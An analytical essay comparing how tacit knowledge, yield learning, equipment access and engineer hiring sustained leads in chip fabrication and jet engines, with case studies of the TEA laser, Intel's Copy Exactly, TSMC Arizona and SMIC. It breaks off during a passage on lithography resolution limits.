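# Why leads in chip fabrication and jet engines lasted, and whether training frontier AI resembles them

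## The question, the two industries and what tacit knowledge means

Advanced computer chips and airliner engines are among the most difficult goods to manufacture, and very few companies can make either. The science behind them has been public for decades. Chinese engineers could read the textbooks and patents and examine the finished products, and the Chinese state had money to spend, yet China has remained behind. In engines, the gap goes back to at least 1986, when Deng Xiaoping made domestic production a strategic goal, according to Aakash's *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”*. The essay estimates that China is still at least a decade behind, forty years later.

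One possible explanation is that people in the factories know things that papers and patents leave out. Aakash argues this for turbine blades, the small metal wings that hot gas drives round inside an engine. In Aakash's account, the formula of the base alloy and the science of casting a blade as a single crystal of metal are well understood. Newcomers lack a feel for which setting to change when too many castings fail, knowledge of the trace elements that prevent faults which appear only after long service, and the memory of earlier trials. This is an essayist's argument, unsupported by measurements. There are other possible explanations: the United States and its allies have kept some machines from China, Chinese plants have had fewer parts to practise on, and the leaders kept improving. Any of these could keep a gap open even if all the factories' know-how were published.

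China does not seem to have lacked written knowledge. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, a July 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, assembles almost 14 million Chinese patent publications and concentrates on technologies that the US Department of Defense calls critical. As the number of Chinese patents in those fields rose, their quality did not fall relative to American ones, by four measures based on the patents' text. Fewer than one in ten of these Chinese patents involved an inventor with American training or experience. Patenting was also associated with other signs of innovative progress. But a patent describes a method without showing how many good parts a factory will get from it.

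### What the two industries make

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. It builds up patterned layers on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, until the wafer carries many copies of a chip. The foundry's skill is in making the design work on wafer after wafer.

TSMC of Taiwan leads the foundry market. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of nearly $40.2 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that this share is a record. Samsung of South Korea was second with 5.9%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, was third with 5.4%.

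SMIC has nearly caught Samsung in sales, but sales are a poor guide to technology. Orders for AI processors filled all of TSMC's capacity at "5/4 nm" and "3 nm", and "2 nm" brought in its first revenue. (These names label generations of manufacturing and do not measure anything on the chip.) SMIC, which made a 7 nm phone chip for Huawei in 2023, grew mainly by selling chips for PCs and notebooks and the lesser chips that surround an AI processor. Samsung's position suggests that factors specific to China cannot fully explain TSMC's lead, since Samsung is a rich firm in an allied country and takes in about a twelfth of TSMC's foundry revenue.

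Almost every modern airliner uses turbofan engines. In the engine's core, a compressor squeezes air, fuel burns in that air, and the hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor and a large fan at the front. Scientific American's *Working Knowledge* identifies the fan as the big advance over earlier jets. Much of the air it takes in provides thrust by flowing around the core.

Even fewer firms make commercial jet engines. In *Made in China 2025*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Richard Aboulafia (2025) counts three builders in two countries: General Electric and Pratt & Whitney in the United States, and Rolls-Royce in Britain. Safran of France takes part through CFM, its joint venture with General Electric. In *Data*, a forecast for Aviation Week, Fafard expects airlines to receive more than 42,000 engines between 2026 and 2035, over half of them from CFM and 21% from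 Pratt & Whitney.

### What China has spent

For chips, the best-documented sum is the capital of China's state-backed Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) lists three rounds: 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. They total 686.8 billion yuan, or about $96 billion at the exchange rates Lim uses. The American CHIPS Act offered $53 billion in incentives.

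Chinese local governments and the firms themselves put in money on top of the Big Fund's capital, but not all of the money turned into skill. The city of Wuhan backed a foundry that hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers, ran for three years and closed in June 2021 without selling a chip. Lim blames the failure on malpractice and fraud, which left the foundry far short of funds. Investigators also pursued the head of the Big Fund.

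The figures for engine spending are much less complete. In August 2016 the government merged several state aerospace businesses into the Aero Engine Corporation of China. DW's *New China jet engine maker* (2016) reported a registered capital of 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) and more than 96,000 staff. Registered capital is the amount owners commit to a company, not what the company or the state has since spent on engines. Aakash writes of "hundreds of billions" since 1986 but gives no currency or source.

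The consultancy AlixPartners says CFM invested more than $5 billion in developing its Leap engine, and General Electric more than $10 billion in two others, the GEnx and the GE9X. So the new corporation started with enough capital for perhaps one programme of the Leap's size, and it had several engines to develop. That money was plentiful is therefore safer to say of chips than of engines. Engines can be very profitable, however. The big Western engine makers took 47% of all profit in commercial aerospace in 2025, at a margin of 19.5%. That is hard to reconcile with another part of Aakash's argument, that thin margins make the business unattractive to newcomers, although today's profits go to firms that paid for their engines years ago.

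### Tacit and codified knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people or organisations use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, patents, drawings, recipes or code that a trained stranger can follow. It can be secret, like a process recipe on a company's private server, but a thief could copy it.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi (1966) made the general claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His example there is that we can pick out a face among a million without being able to explain how.

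A third example, from Polanyi's earlier book *Personal Knowledge*, is closer to engineering. He imagined a map of the human body made of a thousand thin slices. He argued that the slices would fix the position of every organ, but a student who had learned them all would still not know the body as a surgeon does. A sceptic can answer that the slices, with their order and spacing, are explicit knowledge of the layout, however much trouble the student has with them. The dispute makes little practical difference in a factory. A complete set of engine drawings specifies the shape of every part, but people still have to learn to make parts that match, and this takes time whether or not we call what they learn tacit knowledge.

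### The TEA laser

Polanyi argued from examples. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how know-how spread in one case, a gas laser called the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"). At ordinary air pressure, an electric current through gas tends to collapse into an arc, and the laser fails. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending the current across the tube instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form, and announced the device early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

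In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others. To check his list, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. He found no others. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Success was easy to judge because a laser either worked or did not.

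Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or one of their people had spent time there. The last of these happened in four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped. Going through a middleman did not help; twice, people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

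Some of this was mild secrecy. Scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, and some published enough to claim priority but too little to help a rival. More interestingly, the builders did not know which details of their own machines mattered. The success of one laser turned out to depend on the inductance of a transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make, but two others built working lasers with cruder ones. One of them filed its electrodes roughly from templates, and the other, an American laboratory, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

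Collins was careful not to generalize too far from this case. He chose it to illustrate an argument, and he thought a new experimental field suited that argument unusually well. He also accepted that someone could reinvent the laser without help, since a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version. The written instructions improved too. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, although one American team began by telephoning the article's authors, and changed the electrode material after the call.

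The study is useful for thinking about chips and engines because know-how was nearly the only obstacle. The parts were cheap, no government withheld a machine, and nobody needed mass production. The one loss that Collins estimated, over the electrodes, was perhaps six months and £2,000. A lag of decades would require either a great many such obstacles in sequence or some other cause.

But a single technique can take longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western laboratories tried for years to repeat them and succeeded only in the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the originals. Collins attributes "at least some" of the delay to tacit knowledge.

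### Three reasons why knowledge stays unsaid

Knowledge can go unspoken for different reasons, and the reason affects how hard the knowledge is to copy. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the other person needs to hear. Suppose the technicians in a chip factory always run a few spare wafers through a machine after cleaning it. The recipe may omit this step because everyone in the building does it anyway. A newcomer who knew to ask could learn it in one conversation.

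Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. A worker who smooths a casting by hand may feel when to stop but be unable to describe the pressure. A newcomer has to practise, preferably beside someone who can already do it. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, that science could in principle make this kind explicit too.

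Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and Collins sees no way at present to write it down. His example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable comes from the society that eats the bread. In a factory, the equivalent is the sense that designers, inspectors and customers share of which small flaws in a part are acceptable. An engineer who leaves for a rival takes some of that sense along but leaves behind the colleagues who keep it up to date.

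The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and look alike from outside, so it is easy to misclassify a case. Taber (2013), in a review of the book, gives as an example of the collective kind craft knowledge that moves between laboratories only when they exchange staff. Yet Collins says that a lot of what the laser builders had to learn was relational. The distinction matters to anyone trying to protect or close a lead, because relational knowledge can leak out through one talkative employee, whereas transferring collective knowledge probably requires moving a whole team or developing a new one.

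### Having a product and making the next one

Airlines can fly engines that their own countries cannot build. The C919, China's first large airliner, entered service in 2023 with Leap-1C engines from CFM. Aboulafia says China has no engine joint venture with the three Western engine companies because all three refused to hand over any meaningful design or production technology. A Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, missed its planned service date of 2020. France, which Aboulafia ranks second in the world in aircraft manufacturing, also has no history of building its own airliner engines.

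Building somebody else's design is a middle stage between owning a product and making its successor. Shanghai assembled 35 MD-80 airliners under licence from the American firm McDonnell Douglas. Aboulafia writes that, by most accounts, China's later C909 regional jet grew out of the MD-80, a much larger aircraft, and so carries structure that a small jet does not need. The C909 weighs 14% more than Embraer's E175, which has the same number of seats and basically the same engines. If those accounts are right, the Shanghai manufacturer learned how to build an MD-80 but much less about why its designers had made it that way.

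Frontier AI models are the most capable general systems of their time. They raise the same question because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Does the ability to train the next model spread as easily as those files, or does part of it stay with the people, machines and accumulated practice of a few companies, as it has in chips and engines?

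## How a chip factory learns to make working chips

Most of the machines in a chip factory, or fab, come from a handful of suppliers that also sell to the owner's competitors. The owner contributes the process: the order in which wafers go through the machines, the settings at each one, and the routines that keep results consistent from day to day. Wong and Plummer, in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, compare a chip design to a recipe, and process development to planning the restaurant and its kitchen. They say that companies learn this work slowly and hold much of it as tacit knowledge, which keeps newcomers out. They offer no measurements of this, but economists have measured parts of it, and chip companies run something like an experiment whenever they move a process into a new building.

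### One pass through the fab

A typical layer begins with deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a thin film of, for example, metal or an insulator. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating, called resist, over the film. In the next step, lithography, a machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist, using deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or, for the finest layers of the newest processes, extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, and etching then removes the film where the resist is gone.

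Some layers also need doping, in which a machine shoots charged atoms into chosen areas of the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Polishing then flattens the surface so that the next pattern is in focus. Between steps, instruments measure film thickness, line width and the alignment between layers, and detect stray particles.

The fab repeats variations of this sequence dozens of times. A leading process needs more than 2,000 tightly coordinated steps, according to Chiang in *TSMC Arizona yields depend on Taiwan's on-site experts*. In the mid-1990s, a process had more than a hundred steps, made up of hundreds of smaller operations, according to *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996). A wafer takes roughly three months to go through the whole process, or at least four for some of the most advanced chips, and it spends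 much of that time waiting for a free machine.

Errors compound over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is about 90%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 37%. With 2,000 steps, the two figures fall to 82% and 14%, so a difference too small to notice at a single machine can decide whether the fab makes money. Textbooks such as *Microchip Fabrication* teach engineers to calculate a fab's overall yield from the yields of its steps.

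Real fabs are more forgiving than this in one way, since workers can strip off a badly printed layer of resist and print it again. But steps can also interact to cause failures. For example, a film may pass its thickness test and still peel off when a later step heats it.

### Defects and yield

A fab can lose whole wafers during processing, or it can finish a wafer and find that some of the chips on it don't work. When people quote a fab's yield they usually mean the share of chips on finished wafers that pass their tests. The simplest formula for it is

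Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. The formula holds if defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops, and a single one is enough to kill a chip. A × D is then the average number of defects per chip, and exp(−A × D) is the probability that a given chip has none.

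The exponential comes from dividing the chip into n tiny squares, each with a chance of A × D / n of containing a defect. The squares' chances of having no defect multiply, as they did for the steps, so the chance that the whole chip has no defect is (1 − A × D / n) raised to the power n. This approaches exp(−A × D) as the squares shrink.

| Defects per cm² | Chip area | Yield, random defects | Yield, clustered defects |
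| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 cm² | 90% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 8 cm² | 45% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1 cm² | 61% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 8 cm² | 2% | 11% |

A phone's main processor is about 1 cm², and the largest AI chips are about 8 cm². At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a foundry could still make the smaller chip profitably if the price were high enough, but it would have almost no chance of doing so with the larger one.

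The formula is too simple because real defects tend to cluster. A scratch, or a flake from the wall of a machine, ruins several neighbouring chips but leaves the rest of the wafer intact, so at the same average defect density, more chips have no defects. A common correction replaces the exponential with (1 + A × D / α) raised to the power −α, where a small α means strong clustering. The last column of the table uses α = 2 as an illustration. The patent *Methods and systems for predicting IC chip yield* includes a clustering factor of this kind and a separate term for "systematic yield", which covers losses not caused by stray particles, such as a shape that the process cannot make reliably.

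Designers can also rescue some faulty chips by building in spare circuits, or by switching off the broken part and selling the chip as a cheaper model. A reported yield is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the chip's size and what the seller counts as a working chip.

Manufacturers have to recover the cost of bad chips from the good ones, so a yield of 80% raises the cost of each good chip by 25%. Appleyard and colleagues applied this to eight processes for making one kind of memory chip, assuming that every wafer cost $1,000. The average chip cost $15 before yield losses. One early producer with poor yields paid nearly $14 more per chip than the best of the eight, and for another process, which started extraordinarily badly, the gap reached $1,466. Even so, entering the market late generally cost more than starting with poor yields, because memory prices fell so fast. Companies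 therefore had good reason to begin production before they fully understood a process, and to learn partly from wafers they hoped to sell.

### Tracing one fault

Suppose the final tests show that yield has dropped from 80% to 70%. An engineer first looks for a pattern, such as dead chips that form a ring near the edge of the wafer or appear only in batches that went through one etching machine. In the procedure taught by Semitracks, a training company, the engineer then thinks of causes that would fit the pattern and checks them against data the fab already has. If that doesn't reveal the cause, the engineer collects more data or sends some of the chips to a laboratory for failure analysis. Once the team has found the source, it tries a fix on a set of control wafers.

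If the suspect step comes early in the process and only a finished chip can show whether the fix worked, the fab waits about three months to find out. That allows roughly four attempts a year if it runs them one after another. Fabs shorten the wait by testing simple structures partway through the process, and they run many experiments at once. But each experiment uses wafers, machine time and engineers' time that could have gone towards making chips for sale.

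The causes can be minor details. Intel's engineers found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water affected their results, and in one case the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect. A departing engineer could tell a rival about the hose in a sentence. So a good part of what people call a fab's tacit knowledge may be a very long list of facts that are hard to discover but easy to pass on, though some of them would be useless to a rival with different equipment.

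### Learning from output and learning from experiments

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much production experience lowers a chipmaker's costs. They used quarterly shipments for 32 firms making seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, between 1974 and 1992. Early in a chip's production, as much as 90% of output could be faulty, and with experience that share could fall below 10%. On average, a firm's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would cut costs to roughly a tenth of their starting level.

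The estimate depends on what counts as experience. Irwin and Klenow counted all the chips a firm had made plus a fraction of those its rivals had made, and estimated that fraction at about 0.3. A firm therefore learned around three times as much from one of its own chips as from a rival's. But rivals can still account for most of a firm's experience because together they make so many chips. If a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 40 million, its experience is 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 million chips, of which 12 million come from rivals. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Japanese firms, whose rise in memory chips had alarmed American politicians, learned no faster than others.

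The finding that fits least well with lasting leads is that experience with one generation of memory chips made a noticeable difference in the next in only two cases out of seven. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K memory chips, seven new firms entered the market successfully without any production experience, while five left. If this were true of chips in general, a lead gained by producing more would last for one product cycle, three to five years in this industry, and TSMC's position would be much easier to attack than it has been.

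Irwin and Klenow's study is evidence that having made many older chips doesn't help much by itself, but it doesn't show that every firm starts each generation on equal terms. Irwin and Klenow had no cost figures, so they inferred costs from prices, market shares and an assumption about how buyers respond to price. Output and time also rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average learning rate hardly changed, but the rate for one generation fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for another rose to 32%. More importantly, they gave each firm its own baseline cost, so a persistent advantage in research or organisation counts as part of that baseline and not as learning from the previous chip.

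Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, treated the falling costs of the learning curve as the product of deliberate efforts to improve yield, whereas most earlier studies had treated them as a by-product of volume. Appleyard and colleagues describe an earlier version of the analysis, which used data from a project at the University of California, Berkeley, to track the defect densities of new processes in fabs around the world.

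Defects fell as production volume grew, but managers could speed up the improvement by assigning more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving. The engineers mostly targeted "parametric" faults, which occur when a step goes outside its permitted range, for example by leaving a film too thick. These faults are more common in new processes, because nobody yet knows exactly where the limits are.

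Introducing a new process, however, drew engineers away from a fab's older processes and disrupted learning on them. Fabs that began with high defect densities also struggled to catch up with the best, particularly on the processes with the smallest features. Large differences between firms remained even after Hatch and Mowery accounted for differences in management. These may partly reflect tacit knowledge, but they also include the effects of anything else the researchers did not measure.

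I think the two studies fit together better than they first appear to.

Irwin and Klenow allow in a footnote that learning may need managers' attention as well as output. A factory needs both wafers to experiment on and engineers to study them. A rich newcomer can hire more engineers and run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait three months to see how a wafer turned out.

### Copying what nobody can explain

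Hatch and Mowery also found that a company effectively loses some knowledge when it moves a process from the fab that developed it to a mass-production fab, because part of what the engineers learned applies only to the original fab. Companies did better if they had a dedicated development fab, put it close to the production fab and used the same equipment in both. Intel went about as far as possible in matching equipment between fabs.

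In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later chaired the company, describes how Intel learned from Japanese chipmakers. In the mid-1980s they were making chips more cheaply and reliably than Intel. Barrett went to Japan about 20 times and took planeloads of colleagues to tour factories there. After two years they concluded that the factories were applying statistics and engineering discipline and expecting a lot of their production lines, and that none of this was very sophisticated or secret. Intel trained its whole staff in the same methods, and by 1990 Japanese executives were coming to see how Intel did it.

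In this case, a large manufacturing gap closed in about five years, mostly through codified methods and willing hosts. But the account comes from an executive describing his own success, and Intel had meanwhile left the memory business, where Japanese competition was fiercest.

Intel still found it nearly impossible to move a product from one of its own plants to another. It had about six large plants that nominally ran the same technology, but each manager had chosen different equipment and recipes. Barrett told a meeting of 21 senior manufacturing executives that every plant would now be the same, and that he would overrule them if they voted against it.

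The policy, Copy Exactly, requires a new fab to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Barrett says that even the paint and the floor tiles match. Engineers may depart from the original only if copying is physically impossible, as with the different mains voltage in European plants, or if a change has an overwhelming benefit. An engineer would not be allowed to install a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line, even with a promise to keep the pressure the same. The two arrangements might behave differently as they age or when the pressure is changing, and nobody has tested for that.

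Engineers can copy the paint without believing that it matters, because finding out which of thousands of interacting details matter would take far more work than copying them all. Even the builders of the TEA laser, a far simpler device, did not know which details mattered. Copying everything also makes faults easier to trace. In one transfer, Intel's engineers found a subtle flaw in a chip's metal lines. They had only a short list of differences between the two fabs to check, and within a week they traced the flaw to a typing error in a recipe.

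Engineers must also find the cause of a mismatch rather than compensate for it. If a film comes out slightly thin in the new fab, they may not simply lengthen the deposition step, since that could upset something they aren't measuring. Improvements are welcome, but every fab has to adopt them together.

Under Intel's older approach, one new factory took about a year to match the original factory's yields. With the first process that Intel moved by Copy Exactly, two new factories matched the development fab's yields from the start. These are Intel's own figures, and other things changed between the two processes, but a drop from a year to almost nothing is unlikely to be chance. Gasser (1998) concludes in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* that uncontrolled innovation by engineers can limit output during a transfer.

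Copy Exactly works when a company copies its own factory. The team setting up the new factory needs full cooperation from the original one, the right to inspect its production line and, above all, the same machines. A rival has neither the cooperation nor the right to inspect, and if a government withholds a machine, the rival must also work out new settings for every step that interacts with it. The method also does not help anyone develop the next process, and it did not keep Intel ahead of TSMC.

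### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's plant in Phoenix is a more recent test of how well a company can teach its methods when it wants to, this time across an ocean. TSMC had tried something similar in 1996, when it set up WaferTech, a joint venture in Washington state. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) recount in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that costs exceeded nearly every estimate and managers on the two sides struggled to coordinate. TSMC took four years to get the plant running normally, and even then the plant's profit margin was 20–25% lower than that of the Taiwanese fabs on identical products.

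TSMC announced the Arizona project in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in a chip plant. That shortage had little to do with secrets of the manufacturing process. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train the workers. The first fab reached high-volume production in late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It makes chips on N4, a 4 nm-class process.

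The second fab has fallen further behind schedule. TSMC first aimed to start 3 nm production there in 2026, and now aims for the second half of 2027. It finished the structure in 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected it to start moving equipment into the building in the last quarter of 2026. After that, engineers have to get the line to produce good chips consistently, and customers have to qualify their own designs on it.

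The latest public figure for Arizona's yield seems to be from October 2024, when the head of TSMC Arizona said it was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons why this comparison favors the new plant. TSMC had already been running the process in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, so Arizona started with settings that others had perfected. And much of Arizona's early output consisted of chips of around 1 cm², while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia processors of nearly 8 cm². At the same defect density, chips of those two sizes could have yields of 90% and 45%, as the table above shows. The four-point lead is therefore good evidence that the transfer had not failed, but it does little to show that Arizona was better.

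TSMC's Arizona site has since taken on harder work. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, GeekRadar reports. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) describes the first large Nvidia AI processors made there, which are still flown to Taiwan for packaging. Chen writes that the first fab now contributes to TSMC's profits.

Chiang credits the yields to Taiwanese experts on site, and Cheng (2026), in *Rebuilding the American edge*, treats the project as an example of how hard it is for a country to restore technical expertise it has lost. That may be right, but TSMC sent the experts together with a mature process and several of its usual building contractors. It has not tried to do without any of them, so this one case can't show how much the experts alone contributed.

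The Arizona plant also lacks Taiwan's dense network of suppliers. TSMC executives say they can get anything they need in Taiwan within an hour. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on an outside company, Linde, in Arizona. In 2025 an outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, although TSMC has not disclosed how much of the fall the outage caused.

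### How volume and customers help TSMC

As the dominant foundry, TSMC has far more wafers to learn from than any competitor. Some of the benefit is that small differences between machines are easier to detect with more chips. Suppose two machines are meant to be identical, but one spoils 2% of chips and the other 1%. By a standard calculation, an engineer needs about 2,300 chips from each machine to have a good chance of noticing the difference, and more if the bad chips come in clusters. A busy fab makes that many quickly, while a fab with few orders may use the worse machine for a long time before anyone notices. Sales also pay for the engineers who, according to Hatch and Mowery's evidence, do much of the learning.

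The mix of customers also helps. A new process usually begins with so many defects per unit of area that very large chips are not saleable, though small ones are. Makers of phone chips can therefore buy the early output and in effect pay for the improvement that later makes large AI chips affordable. Wong and Plummer partly attribute TSMC's rise to its focus on the most advanced chips after it won Apple as a key customer. TSMC now serves hundreds of companies whose designs strain a process in different ways, so a weakness may show up in one customer's chip before it spoils another's.

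Both groups of customers already plan to use A14, the process TSMC intends to put into volume production in 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that A14 is progressing faster than TSMC's 2 nm process did at the same stage. This is some evidence that skill carries over between generations, which Irwin and Klenow mostly did not find in memory chips, but it comes from TSMC, which sells the process.

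In Evertiq's *Explaining Taiwan's lead in advanced semiconductor manufacturing*, the industry veteran Marco Mezger emphasises focus as well as size. Mezger argues that Taiwanese foundries could devote themselves almost entirely to yield and reliability because they made chips for others, while competitors tried to build up design, manufacturing and domestic suppliers at the same time. High volume does not guarantee a lead, since Intel made huge numbers of its own processors and still fell behind.

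TSMC's good yields attract customers, whose orders give it the volume to improve its yields further. A new foundry faces a serious obstacle because it needs large orders to improve its yields, but large customers want to see good yields before they place orders. A government can overcome this by steering domestic customers to the new foundry and covering its losses while it learns.

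## China's chipmakers: hired engineers, missing machines and results

TSMC could send its own experts to Arizona, but a Chinese foundry that wanted their help had to hire them away. SMIC did this from the beginning. Its founder, Richard Chang, was a former senior TSMC employee who left Taiwan for the mainland in 2000. De Chant (2021) reports in *The Titan of Taiwan* that SMIC recruited 180 engineers from TSMC and told them to bring documents and secrets with them. A TSMC quality control manager also passed trade secrets to SMIC.

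TSMC sued SMIC in 2003 and again in 2006 over patents and trade secrets. China Brief's *Star Hostage* counts the suits as successes. SMIC settled the first in 2005 for $175 million. In the second, a California jury found against SMIC in November 2009. SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares, and Chang resigned.

Will Hunt, an analyst at Georgetown University, told De Chant that many of TSMC's important secrets "aren't recorded anywhere" and exist only in the minds of the people who need them. But documents must have mattered too, or SMIC would have had little reason to ask for them. The recruits were probably most useful when they had the documents, because they could tell which parts mattered and what was missing. Even with both, SMIC did not catch up with TSMC. In 2017 SMIC's best process was 28 nm, which TSMC had introduced in 2011.

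### Liang Mong-song

In October 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song as co-chief executive. Liang had been a senior research manager at TSMC before moving to Samsung, which released 14 nm chips slightly before TSMC released its equivalent. TSMC sued him over the move, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

SMIC started volume production at 14 nm in late 2019. A year later, Liang wrote a resignation letter in a dispute over another executive's appointment, although he ended up staying. In it, he claimed to have led more than 2,000 engineers from 28 nm to 7 nm, five generations of technology by his count, in about three years, and said most companies would have needed at least ten years. He had good reason to play up his record, but a simple 7 nm-class chip from SMIC did surprise outside observers in 2022. The Huawei phone processor of 2023 used a second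 version of the process, called N+2, which is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

Liang's career is the best single piece of evidence that engineers take know-how with them, since two companies advanced quickly after hiring him. But he was one of many recruits. Tiffert, in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, cites a 2019 estimate that more than 3,000 engineers had moved from Taiwan to China for two or three times their old pay. They made up nearly a tenth of Taiwan's semiconductor research workforce and included entire production teams. SMIC also received state subsidies equal to 40% of its revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with about 3% at TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

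Hiring a famous engineer was not enough without a working factory. The failed Wuhan foundry hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former chief operating officer of TSMC who was at least as eminent as Liang. But Liang joined a company that had made chips for more than fifteen years and already had production lines to experiment on.

Liang also wrote in his letter that work had begun on the hardest parts of 5 nm and 3 nm, and that full development was waiting only for an EUV machine, which he could not bring. The recruits also could not bring TSMC's customers, its suppliers, or what their old colleagues went on to learn. A fab that keeps losing staff has to keep teaching the same things to new people, and SMIC had trouble holding on to its employees. In 2020, 17% of them left, compared with 12.5% across the Chinese chip industry, and Tiffert describes production engineers moving to chip design for better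 pay and shorter hours.

People have continued to move between the companies. China Brief found profiles of dozens of former TSMC specialists working at Huawei on a Chinese networking site similar to LinkedIn, in jobs such as etching, lithography and yield engineering. Some had come from TSMC's plants in China, one of which has made 16 nm chips since 2018. The profiles show where people went, but not how much they knew or whether that knowledge helped Huawei.

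### The machines SMIC could not buy

Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, which cost about $250 million each. SMIC ordered one in 2018, the year the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Export controls on other machines came later, in stages.

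| When | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | The Netherlands lets ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China lapse |
| December 2020 | The United States blacklists SMIC and blocks American equipment needed specifically for 10 nm and below |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts tools, parts and American staff for Chinese plants making advanced logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands require licences for many advanced tools, including ASML's newer immersion DUV machines |
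| 2024 | The Netherlands extends its licensing to two older immersion models; the United States adds more types of tool |

The best DUV machines are "immersion" machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. SMIC needed them for its 7 nm process and could still buy them while Liang's team was developing that process. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* attributes even SMIC's newest process to equipment bought before 2022, along with some domestic tools. China also kept buying chipmaking equipment, spending a record $49.5 billion in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

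SMIC's history is therefore a rough natural experiment. Much the same team had suitable machines down to 7 nm but lacked the standard machine for anything finer. SMIC advanced quickly to 7 nm and has moved more slowly since. Part of the slowdown may be because each generation is harder than the last for every chipmaker, but the pattern suggests that by 2020 a shortage of skilled people was no longer SMIC's main constraint.

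### Making fine lines with coarse light

Engineers describe a pattern of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The finest pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is, in theory,

pitch = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which gives 71 nm. In production the limit is nearer 80 nm. Standard EUV machines, at 13.5 nm and 0.33, have a theoretical limit of 20 nm and a practical one of around 30 nm.

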